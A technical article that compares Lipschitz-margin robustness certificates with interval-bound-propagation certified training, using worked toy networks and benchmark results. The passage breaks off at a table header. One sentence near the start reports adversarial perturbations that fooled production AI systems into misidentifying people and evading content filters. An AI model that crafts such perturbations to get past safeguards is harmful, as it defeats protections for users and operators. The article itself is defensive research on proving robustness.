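# Lipschitz-margin certification compared with IBP-based certified training

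## What a robustness certificate says and how it is scored

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, can alter the class a classifier predicts for it. For neural networks, two families of methods produce such proofs with a reasonable amount of computation. Lipschitz-margin certification limits how fast the network's outputs can change and compares that limit with the gap between the top two class scores. Certified training based on interval bound propagation (IBP) computes bounds on the network's outputs for a whole set of possible inputs at once, and trains the network so that these bounds can prove robustness. Both methods address the sensitivity of neural networks to small input changes, which researchers have studied mostly in image classifiers.

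### Adversarial examples and the case for proof

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by shifting each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. They explain that small changes to many pixels add up. If a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by εmn. Because images have many pixels, this total can be large even when ε is small. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used techniques more than a decade old to compute perturbations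 on public models that fooled production systems including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% in tests on misidentifying people and evading content filters.

When an attack on a defence fails, either no adversarial example exists within the size limit or the attack missed one. The record of published defences favours the second explanation. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy, cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then wrote three new attacks that succeeded every time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported breaking seven of nine defences accepted at a single conference. Researchers responded by testing their defences against attacks designed specifically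 for them. Almost all of the thirteen defences examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) had been tested this way, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all thirteen.

Adversarial training has held up better, but it still gives no guarantee. It trains the network on perturbed inputs that an attack finds during training. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the network's error and pulls the result back inside the size limit.

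A certificate covers every perturbation up to the stated size, so it does not depend on any particular attack. It guarantees only that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, so an image that an attacker has already altered can have a valid certificate for the wrong class. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer for every input is certifiable everywhere but useless. This matters less on a benchmark, because the test set has correct labels and researchers count only the certificates attached to correct predictions.

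### Norms, radius and margin

A norm measures how small a perturbation is. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

If every pixel in a four-pixel grey image changes by 0.1, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 0.1 and the ℓ2 norm is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. If only one pixel changes, by 0.2, both norms are 0.2. The two perturbations have the same ℓ2 norm, but their ℓ∞ norms differ by a factor of two, and with thousands of pixels the factor can be far larger. Neither norm matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede, but both are conventions that make the question of robustness precise.

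The radius, written ε, is the maximum size of perturbation that a certificate covers. Radii are often written as fractions of 255 because an 8-bit image stores brightness in 255 steps. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 therefore allows every pixel value to change by up to two steps. For an image with two pixels, the perturbations within a given radius fill a disc in the ℓ2 norm and a square in the ℓ∞ norm.

A classifier gives each class a score, the logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. The margin is the difference between the highest logit and the next highest. A prediction can change only when another class catches up, so certifying an input x with predicted class y means showing that

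f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every other class j and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where f_j is the logit of class j. A large margin at x itself proves very little. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, plot the margin around one photograph for two networks. In an ordinary ResNet-56 the margin starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The other network has a bounded rate of change, and for the same photograph it gives a certified radius of about 0.24.

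### Sound, incomplete and complete verification

A verifier is a program that tries to prove this inequality. It is sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the radius. Soundness is the minimum requirement, because an unsound verifier's certificates are not proofs.

A sound verifier can be incomplete or complete. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the margin between the predicted class's score and each other class's score. If all of these bounds are positive, the input is certified. If any is negative, either an adversarial example exists or the bound was too loose, and the result doesn't show which. A complete verifier, given enough time, always produces either a proof of robustness or a counterexample.

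Searching an ℓ∞ box for a misclassified input can take a long time. Most networks in this field use the ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so each ReLU is either on or off. When the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function and the search becomes a linear program, which computers solve in polynomial time. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, show that the search is in the class NP because a guessed pattern can be checked with a linear program.

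To prove the other half of the result, that the search is at least as hard as any problem in NP, Sälzer and Lange encode 3SAT in a network. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula. The network's inputs stand for the variables, small groups of ReLUs compute NOT and OR, and a final unit adds up the satisfied clauses. An input that makes this sum equal the number of clauses solves the formula, so a fast complete verifier could also solve 3SAT quickly. Because network inputs are real numbers and could fall between true and false, the construction must also force each one to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues, who proposed the result in 2017, included a component for this, but it did not work, and Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that does. They also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single layer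 and a single output.

Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is finding a violation. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the complementary problem, proving that no violation exists, is coNP-hard, again with only one hidden layer and one output.

Complete verification can be slow in practice as well as in the worst case. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could take several hours on one example for a network of 300 neurons. Current complete verifiers use branch and bound. They first try a fast incomplete bound, and where it fails they split the problem into cases, such as a ReLU being on or off, and try again on each. The number of cases can still grow exponentially. Approximation is also hard. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020)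 notes that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would certify.

### Two families of certificate

Some networks may still be easy to certify, and training can produce such networks. Lipschitz-margin methods and IBP-based methods both do this, in different ways.

Lipschitz methods control the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change in a given norm. If a small upper bound on this constant is known, a wide margin cannot vanish over a short distance. Dividing the margin by the bound, with a factor that depends on the norm, gives a certified radius. This calculation requires only one ordinary evaluation of the network. For a normally trained network, the easy bound, which is the product of the layers' constants, is usually so large that the radius is close to zero. Researchers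 therefore build 1-Lipschitz networks, whose layers cannot stretch distances, and train them to produce wide margins. This restricts the architecture. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes long-standing difficulty in scaling such networks, with many models fitting even small datasets poorly.

IBP-based training starts from a chosen radius and replaces each pixel value with an interval. It then computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer, ending with bounds on the logits. The training loss includes the worst case that those bounds allow. The intervals are crude, and *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) notes that their error grows exponentially with depth. Training on them still works better than training on tighter relaxations, which researchers attribute to the rougher loss surface that the latter create. The most effective recent variants mix the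 IBP loss with an adversarial one, which constrains the network less. Plain IBP bounds then certify fewer inputs, so published figures for this family normally come from a branch-and-bound verifier run after training.

Randomized smoothing, a third approach, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee holds with a confidence such as 99.9%, whereas Lipschitz and IBP certificates are deterministic.

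### Scores and benchmarks

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier certifies at the stated radius. Reports should give both, because methods that raise one tend to lower the other. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, criticise the habit of reporting only one point on that trade-off for each method.

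Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. An input without a certificate may still be robust, so a low figure can mean a fragile network or a weak proof. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because an input that an attack breaks is not robust. The gap between the two bounds helps show which explanation applies. Three CIFAR-10 networks from Mao and colleagues, all evaluated in the ℓ∞ norm, illustrate this. MTL-IBP is one of the mixed methods, and its loss is a weighted sum of an adversarial term and an IBP term.

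| Training | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |

These figures don't show whether the adversarially trained network is the most robust of the three. The verifier certified none of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds each, so the network's true robust accuracy could be almost anything up to 72.41%. The certified figure in the bottom row is also low, but because the network itself is weak. Its accuracy under attack is within 0.2 percentage points of its certified accuracy, so a better verifier would barely raise the certified figure.

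The standard tests use a handful of image datasets. MNIST consists of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 hold small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of it. The usual radii, as they appear in CTBENCH for IBP-based training and in *LipNeXt* for Lipschitz networks, are these:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radii (IBP-based training) | ℓ2 radii (Lipschitz networks) |
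|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1, 0.3 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 8/255 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| ImageNet | none | 36/255, 1 |

The two columns use different norms, which is the main obstacle to comparing the families. Hu and colleagues consider only ℓ2, while Mao and colleagues consider only ℓ∞ because, they say, existing certified training algorithms address no other norm. On CIFAR-10, the headline certified accuracies are 73.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 for a LipNeXt network trained without extra data, and 64.41% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 for MTL-IBP. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so the Lipschitz network's nine-point higher accuracy, at a radius eighteen times as large, is not a lead over MTL-IBP. The ℓ2 budget allows a single colour value to move by 36 steps, which exceeds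 the ℓ∞ limit of two. But under the ℓ∞ limit all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image can move by two steps each, a change with an ℓ2 length of about 111/255, three times the ℓ2 budget.

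## Both certificates worked out on one small network

The Lipschitz bound and the IBP bound become loose under different conditions. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two logits is enough to show this and small enough to check by hand.

### The margin certificate

Let F be the function that maps an image to its vector of logits, and let M be the margin at an image x. Let L be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of F in the ℓ2 norm, so that moving the input by a distance d moves the logit vector by at most L·d. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

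M / (√2·L)

can change the prediction at x. In the ℓ∞ norm the corresponding radius is

M / (2·L),

where L now bounds the ratio of output change to input change in the ℓ∞ norm. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the ℓ2 version. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) gives the condition for every ℓp norm, with a factor of 2^((p−1)/p) in front of L. This factor equals √2 at p = 2 and approaches 2 as p grows.

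For the proof, suppose a perturbation of size ε changes the winning logit by a and some rival logit by b. Their gap was at least M and changes by a − b, so the new gap is at least M − (|a| + |b|). The Lipschitz bound limits the size of the vector of logit changes to L·ε, and a and b are two entries of that vector.

- In the ℓ2 norm, a² + b² can be at most (L·ε)². The sum |a| + |b| is then largest when the two are equal, at L·ε/√2 each, which makes √2·L·ε in total.
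- In the ℓ∞ norm, |a| and |b| can each reach L·ε, which makes 2·L·ε in total.

The gap therefore stays positive if √2·L·ε < M in the first case, or 2·L·ε < M in the second. The same argument applies to every other class, so the predicted class cannot change.

The Lipschitz-margin certificate is exact only if the highest logit can fall while the second-highest rises by the same amount, with the network changing at its maximum rate all the way to the decision boundary. Otherwise, the true radius is larger than the certified one.

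Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a variant that bounds each logit difference separately. If the last layer is linear, with weight vectors w_y and w_j for classes y and j, the difference between these two logits has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_sub·‖w_y − w_j‖, where L_sub bounds the Lipschitz constant of the network without its last layer. Dividing each logit difference by its constant and taking the smallest result gives a certified radius. This helps when two classes have similar weight vectors, because their logits then tend to rise and fall together.

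### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

The margin certificate needs a value for L. If one function stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, then the two in sequence stretch them by at most L₁·L₂. For a network with K linear layers and ReLUs in between, this gives the product bound:

L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

In the ℓ2 norm, ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so it contributes a factor of 1. Biases cancel when one output is subtracted from another. For parallel branches with Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂, Tsuzuku and colleagues use L₁ + L₂ if the network adds the branches' outputs and √(L₁² + L₂²) if it concatenates them.

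The product equals the true constant only if the direction each layer stretches most is mapped to the direction the next layer stretches most, and the ReLUs in between leave it unchanged. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* that the bound must also hold for every pair of inputs, including distant pairs. A steep slope in one part of the input space therefore shrinks the certificates for all inputs.

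The ℓ∞ operator norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any of its rows. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) found the product bound loose in this norm. They worked in ℓ2 and pointed to methods others had designed for ℓ∞, including IBP.

Programs usually compute spectral norms with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, rescaling it each time. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives too small an L and too large a radius, as Brau and colleagues warn. A rough estimate is acceptable during training. Leino and colleagues save time by carrying the vector over from one training step to the next, then run the method to convergence after training.

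### The IBP rules

IBP needs no Lipschitz constant. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each neuron's interval by its midpoint m and its half-width r. At the input, m is the pixel value and r is the ℓ∞ radius ε. A linear layer with weights W and biases b then turns these into

new midpoint = W·m + b, new half-width = |W|·r,

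where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. A weighted sum reaches its extreme when each input moves as far as it can in the direction that its weight favours, so the contributions add up without regard to sign.

For a ReLU, IBP switches back to the interval's lower and upper ends and applies the ReLU to each. This is correct because the ReLU never decreases as its input grows. An interval from −1 to 2 becomes 0 to 2, and one from −3 to −1 becomes the single value 0.

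A certificate requires the lower bound on the true class's logit to exceed the upper bound on every other class's logit. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network.

Each rule is exact for a single neuron whose inputs vary independently. After the first layer, a neuron's inputs no longer vary independently because they depend on the same pixels. IBP doesn't track this dependence, so its box includes many combinations of values that no network input can produce.

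Gowal and colleagues avoid part of this error at the last layer. The difference between two logits is a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons, with weights w_y − w_j, so IBP can bound it directly instead of bounding the two logits and subtracting. This bound is never looser, because |w_y − w_j| cannot exceed |w_y| + |w_j|, and it is much tighter when both logits depend on the same neuron in the same way.

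### One network, two certificates

The example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer multiplies them by the matrix

W = (1/√2) · [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

and adds a bias of 1 to each result before the ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2 + 1), h₂ = ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/√2 + 1).

The second layer multiplies by the transpose of W, which here is W again, and removes the effect of the biases:

f₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 − √2, f₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2.

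For all inputs between 0 and 1, both ReLUs are active and the logits are f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = x₂. The network predicts class 1 whenever x₁ is larger than x₂.

At the input (0.9, 0.3) the margin is 0.6. The decision boundary is the line x₁ = x₂, and the nearest point on it is (0.6, 0.6), where the two logits tie. Reaching that point changes each input by 0.3, so the exact ℓ∞ radius is 0.3 and the exact ℓ2 radius is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.424. The prediction does not change for perturbations smaller than these radii in their respective norms.

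**Lipschitz certificate.** W preserves Euclidean length, so its spectral norm is 1 and the product bound is 1 · 1 = 1. The certified ℓ2 radius is 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.424, which equals the true robust radius.

**IBP certificate.** Each row of |W| sums to √2, so for ε = 0.1 the hidden half-widths are about 0.141, and the second layer enlarges them to 0.2. The IBP bounds are therefore 0.7 to 1.1 for f₁ and 0.1 to 0.5 for f₂, which guarantees a gap of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. For general ε the guaranteed gap is 0.6 − 4ε, so IBP certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15, half the true value.

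The intervals for the logits are twice as wide as necessary. f₁ could reach its lower bound only if h₁ and h₂ were at their lowest together, but h₁ is lowest when x₂ is low and h₂ is lowest when x₂ is high.

Merging the last layer removes the error in this case. The logit difference is f₁ − f₂ = √2·h₂ − √2, since h₁ cancels. Its lower bound is 0.6 − √2·(√2·ε) = 0.6 − 2ε, so IBP now certifies the exact radius of 0.3.

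The Lipschitz method does no better than plain IBP if it also has to work in the ℓ∞ norm. Each layer then has a norm of √2, so the product bound is 2 and the certificate is 0.6/(2·2) = 0.15. The Lipschitz certificate succeeds in ℓ2 because W preserves Euclidean lengths, but not ℓ∞ lengths.

#### Adding depth

Suppose we stack five such pairs of layers, with a ReLU after every layer but the last and biases that again keep all the ReLUs active. The ten layers still return their input unchanged, and the exact radii are the same as before. The ℓ2 product bound is the product of ten factors of 1, so the Lipschitz certificate stays at 0.424.

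In IBP, each layer multiplies the interval half-widths by √2, so after nine layers they are (√2)⁹·ε ≈ 22.6ε. The merged last layer adds another factor of √2, which makes the guaranteed gap 0.6 − 32ε. This gap is positive only when ε is below 0.6/32 ≈ 0.019, so the certified radius is one sixteenth of the true one.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) explains this loss for purely linear networks, and the example is one as long as its ReLUs stay active. The smallest box that contains all possible outputs has half-widths equal to |W_K · … · W₁| times the input half-widths. IBP uses |W_K| · … · |W₁| instead. Positive and negative terms can cancel only in the first expression, which multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values. In the example, the product of one pair of matrices is the identity, but the product of their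 absolute values is a matrix of ones.

#### Adding an idle neuron

The second change starts again from the single pair and adds a third hidden neuron, ReLU(10·x₁ − 20), which feeds the second logit with a weight of 1. Its output is nonzero only when x₁ exceeds 2, so it never affects the logits for a valid input.

At ε = 0.3, IBP bounds the value entering this neuron between −14 and −8. The ReLU maps both bounds to 0, so the neuron adds nothing to the rest of the calculation. The IBP certificates remain 0.15 without merging and 0.3 with it.

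The product bound doesn't use this information. The first matrix gains the row (10, 0), which raises its spectral norm to √101 ≈ 10.05. The second gains the column (0, 1), which raises its norm to √2. The bound on L is now √202 ≈ 14.2, and the ℓ2 certificate falls to 0.6/(√2 · 14.2) ≈ 0.030. Using the logit difference at the last layer improves it only to 0.034. Even the true global constant, about 10.5 over all real inputs, gives a radius of only 0.040. A local Lipschitz bound, which Huang and colleagues compute by leaving out neurons that stay off near the input, would restore the original certificate.

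| Network | ℓ2 product bound | Lipschitz radius (ℓ2) | Plain IBP radius (ℓ∞) | Merged IBP radius (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 0.424 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| Five pairs | 1 | 0.424 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| One pair and idle neuron | 14.2 | 0.030 | 0.150 | 0.300 |

The exact radii are 0.424 in ℓ2 and 0.3 in ℓ∞ for all three networks. Because the norms differ, the Lipschitz figures in this table can be compared only with each other. For the network in the last row, the product bound in ℓ∞ is 10 · (√2 + 1) ≈ 24.1 and the Lipschitz certificate is about 0.012, compared with 0.15 for plain IBP.

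### How the bounds enter training

All three networks make the same predictions on valid inputs, so an ordinary training loss is the same for all three, while a loss that includes the bound can differ. Such a loss is usually built from cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which falls as the correct logit rises above the others. With two classes, cross-entropy equals ln(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the correct logit minus the wrong one.

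#### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·ε·L to every logit except the correct class's, then compute the loss as usual. If the correct class still has the highest logit after this addition, the margin exceeds √2·ε·L and the input is certified at radius ε. The product bound is a differentiable function of the weights, so gradient descent can lower the loss by widening margins or by reducing L.

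With ε = 0.2 and the single pair, the handicap is √2 · 0.2 · 1 ≈ 0.28, which narrows the gap from 0.6 to 0.32 and raises the loss from 0.44 to 0.55. With the idle neuron, the handicap is about 4.02, the gap becomes −3.42 and the loss is 3.45. Gradient descent now pushes the weight of 10 strongly toward zero, although the neuron has no effect on any prediction.

The radius ε also controls how much training differs from ordinary training. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that for an extremely large ε the best solution is a constant function. The extra computation is about the same as adding one image to each training batch.

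#### The extra class in GloRo

Leino and colleagues leave the existing logits alone and add a new one, for an extra class that means "cannot certify". Their networks are called GloRo Nets, short for globally robust. If class j has the highest logit and K_i is a Lipschitz bound for logit i alone, the new logit is

f_⊥ = the largest value of f_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε over all classes i other than j.

Let f_j be the predicted class's output. f_⊥ is the highest value that any other class's output would reach within the radius if it rose as fast as possible and also gained the most that f_j could lose. If f_j is higher than f_⊥, no other class can overtake it within the radius, so the prediction is certified. If f_⊥ is the highest output, the network abstains.

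In the single-pair example, K₁ and K₂ are both 1. The new logit is 0.3 + 2ε, so the certified ℓ2 radius is only 0.3. A tighter version replaces K_i + K_j with a bound on how fast the difference between the two logits can change. Here that bound is √2, which again gives the exact radius of 0.424.

Training needs no special procedure. The extra class is never the correct answer, so ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of logits penalises both wrong predictions and uncertified ones. Leino and colleagues got better results from a loss with two separate terms:

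cross-entropy of the original logits + λ · KL(output with the extra class ‖ original output).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets the weight of robustness against accuracy.

GloRo and Lipschitz-margin training use the same kind of global bound, but their gradients differ. Lipschitz-margin training raises the logit of every incorrect class, including classes whose decision boundaries are far from the input. GloRo's new logit depends only on the competing class that comes closest to the predicted class. Leino and colleagues give this as one reason their method achieves better certified accuracy.

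#### The IBP loss

For IBP, Gowal and colleagues build a vector of worst-case logits, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. Their training loss combines this vector ẑ with the ordinary logits z:

loss = κ · cross-entropy(z) + (1 − κ) · cross-entropy(ẑ).

The weight κ starts at 1, which gives ordinary training, and falls gradually to 1/2. The radius rises slowly during training from 0, where ẑ and z are identical, to a target that may be larger than the radius used in the final test.

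The example shows why a sudden start is a problem. At ε = 0.1, the merged bound on the logit difference is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 with one pair, giving a worst-case loss of 0.51. With five pairs, the bound is 0.6 − 3.2 = −2.6 and the loss is 2.67, even though both networks compute the same function. Randomly initialised networks are worse. Mao, Müller and colleagues define tightness as the width of the smallest possible output box divided by the width of the IBP box, so 1 means IBP is exact. For a random two-layer linear network with 500 hidden neurons, the ratio of the expected widths is about 0.056. Tightness falls with the square root of the network width and exponentially with depth.

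Starting with a small radius lets the network learn to classify while the boxes are still narrow. Gowal and colleagues tested each part of their method separately and found that increasing ε gradually was necessary. Merging the last layer gave a smaller but consistent gain, mostly in networks with limited capacity.

### Why training makes loose bounds tighter

Many sets of weights can compute the same function, but the bound is tighter for some than for others, and a loss that contains the bound favours those for which it is tight. In the five-pair network, replacing every W with the identity matrix leaves the logits unchanged. Because no terms then need to cancel, IBP certifies the exact 0.3 at any depth. In the network with the idle neuron, deleting that neuron makes the Lipschitz certificate exact again.

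#### Evidence from Lipschitz training

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this effect on a small MNIST network. They compared the product bound with the steepest slope they could find by searching, which underestimates the true constant. The bound was 39.9 times the slope after ordinary training and 1.42 times the slope after Lipschitz-margin training. The median certified ℓ2 radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. An attack on the ordinary network found adversarial examples at a median distance of 0.97, which is less than the median radius certified for the Lipschitz-margin network.

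Leino and colleagues saw the same on larger problems. Their GloRo network for CIFAR-10 had a product bound of 15.8, several orders of magnitude below that of a conventionally trained network, and a search found slopes of up to 11.0. The steepest slopes found were 83% of the bound on MNIST but only 47% on TinyImageNet. If the true constant for the CIFAR-10 network were 11.0, which the search can't prove, a tight bound would raise certified accuracy from 58% to about 64%.

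In principle, a single global Lipschitz constant does not have to limit what a network can certify. Suppose training points from different classes are always more than 2ε apart. Leino and colleagues construct a function that is zero on a boundary midway between the classes and grows in proportion to the distance from it. Its slope is the same everywhere, so its global constant certifies all of these points at radius ε. They caution that training may not find such a function, and that the product bound may be too loose even when it does.

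#### Evidence from IBP training

Gowal and colleagues tracked how the IBP boxes shrank during training on a toy problem with 13 points in a square. At the start, the output box was much larger than the set of outputs the network could produce, but by the end it fitted closely. They then compared IBP with a much slower solver on full-size networks trained with IBP. The solver had ten minutes per image and switched to a faster relaxation if it ran out of time.

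| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Certified accuracy, IBP alone | Certified accuracy, solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% |

On both datasets the gap is smaller at the larger radius. On CIFAR-10 it falls from 5.9 percentage points to 0.5. Loose bounds increase the training loss more when the boxes are larger, so training adjusts the weights more strongly to tighten them.

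Mao, Müller and colleagues measured tightness in small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. At a radius of 2/255, tightness was 0.001 after adversarial training and 0.803 after IBP training. At 8/255, it was 0.007 and 0.977, respectively. They also proved that in linear networks, under conditions on the gradients, a small step that reduces the part of the loss due to the perturbation cannot reduce tightness.

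There is also a guarantee for a ReLU network with one hidden layer when only its first set of weights is trained. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that if the radius is small enough and the hidden layer wide enough, IBP training very probably reaches a point where IBP certifies every training example correctly. IBP's result on those examples then matches their true robustness. The proof does not cover radii above a certain limit, however wide the network is.

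#### The cost in accuracy

Tight bounds restrict what a network can compute. For IBP to be exact in a two-layer linear network, every path from a given input to a given output must change that output in the same direction, so that no contributions cancel. Mao, Müller and colleagues show that under this condition, if the network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the product of its two matrices can be chosen freely. With two inputs and two outputs, for example, the product cannot have three positive entries and one negative entry.

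The same small CIFAR-10 networks had lower clean accuracy after IBP training than after adversarial training. At a radius of 2/255, it was 63.0% compared with 81.2%, and at 8/255 it was 42.2% compared with 69.3%. Mixed losses such as that of MTL-IBP recover part of the lost accuracy by giving up some tightness.

Lipschitz training instead keeps the network's global Lipschitz constant small, which limits how steeply the logits can change anywhere, even in regions that contain no images, where a steep slope would do no harm. But it allows cancellation, and layers that rotate their inputs, like W in the example, don't increase the constant in the ℓ2 norm.

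## The same networks trained both ways: CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm at radius 36/255

Training the same network with both methods and certifying it at the same radius can avoid the mismatch of norms. Lee, Lee and Park (2020), in *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound*, did this on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm, at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. They compared Lipschitz-margin training (LMT), IBP, a convex-relaxation method called CAP, and their own hybrid, box constraint propagation (BCP). Newer networks certify far more images at this radius, but the experiment is still informative because the methods were tested on the same architectures.

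### How CAP and BCP work

CAP is short for convex adversarial polytope. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) replace each ReLU that could be on or off within the radius with a convex region that contains its graph. Finding the smallest gap between two logits in this relaxed network is a convex minimisation problem. Every feasible solution of its dual, a maximisation problem, gives a lower bound on the gap, so they compute a good feasible solution with a single backward pass through the network rather than solve the problem exactly.

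The radius enters this bound through the term ε·‖ν‖, where ν is the vector that the backward pass produces at the input. The norm is ℓ1 for ℓ∞ perturbations and ℓ2 for ℓ2 perturbations, so CAP handles both directly. The backward pass also multiplies the weight matrices together before taking any norm, which preserves the cancellations that IBP loses.

BCP tracks two sets, a ball and a box. Each contains every value that a layer's neurons can take under the allowed perturbations.

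1. Start with a ball of radius ε around the image, and a box of half-width ε that encloses the ball.
2. At each linear layer, multiply the ball's radius by the layer's spectral norm. The centre of the ball is always the vector of unperturbed neuron values.
3. Compute two intervals for each neuron in the next layer. One comes from the ball: if the ball has radius ρ and the neuron has weight vector w, its value can move by at most ‖w‖·ρ. The other comes from applying the IBP rule to the previous box.
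4. Keep the overlap of the two intervals as the new box.
5. At the last hidden layer, find the point inside both the ball and the box that makes the gap between the correct logit and a rival logit as small as possible. Repeat for every rival class.

The overlap in step 4 is

lower limit = max(lower limit from ball, lower limit from box),
upper limit = min(upper limit from ball, upper limit from box).

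The formula printed by Lee and colleagues swaps max and min, so it gives the smallest interval that contains both intervals. This is sound but uses the looser limit at each end. Huang and colleagues give the correct version in their description of BCP.

Step 5 has a simple solution without the box. The gap is a linear function of the last hidden layer, with weights c = w_y − w_j, so the worst point lies at distance ρ from the centre in the direction opposite to c. BCP starts there and moves every coordinate that lies outside the box back to the box's edge. It then stretches the remaining coordinates until the point is on the ball's surface again, and repeats this until no coordinate is outside the box. Each round fixes at least one more coordinate, so the search ends.

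The training loss has the same form as the IBP loss, but the weight on the worst case rises to 1 instead of stopping at 1/2.

#### The small network again

The example from the previous section shows how much the combination can gain. Adding the idle neuron to the last pair of the ten-layer, five-pair network leaves the exact ℓ2 radius at (0.9, 0.3) unchanged at 0.424.

- **Product bound.** With the logit difference at the last layer, the certified radius is 0.034, the same as for a single pair with the idle neuron.
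- **IBP.** The half-widths are ε after the first layer, because each row of W has a Euclidean length of 1. Every later layer multiplies them by √2, so they reach 16ε at the last hidden layer. The gap is then at least 0.6 − 22.6ε, and the certified radius is 0.027.
- **BCP.** The ball holds the half-widths at ε through all the layers, and the box shows that the idle neuron stays off. The gap is at least 0.6 − √2·ε, which gives the exact radius of 0.424.

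The gain depends on where the idle neuron is. If it is in the first pair instead, the ball grows by a factor of 14.2 there and does not shrink afterward. The box then grows from layer to layer, as in IBP, until it is about as wide as the ball. BCP certifies only 0.030, the same as the product bound.

### The 2020 results

The name 4C3F means four convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and the other names follow the same pattern. All these networks use ReLUs. The attack is PGD with 100 steps.

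| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
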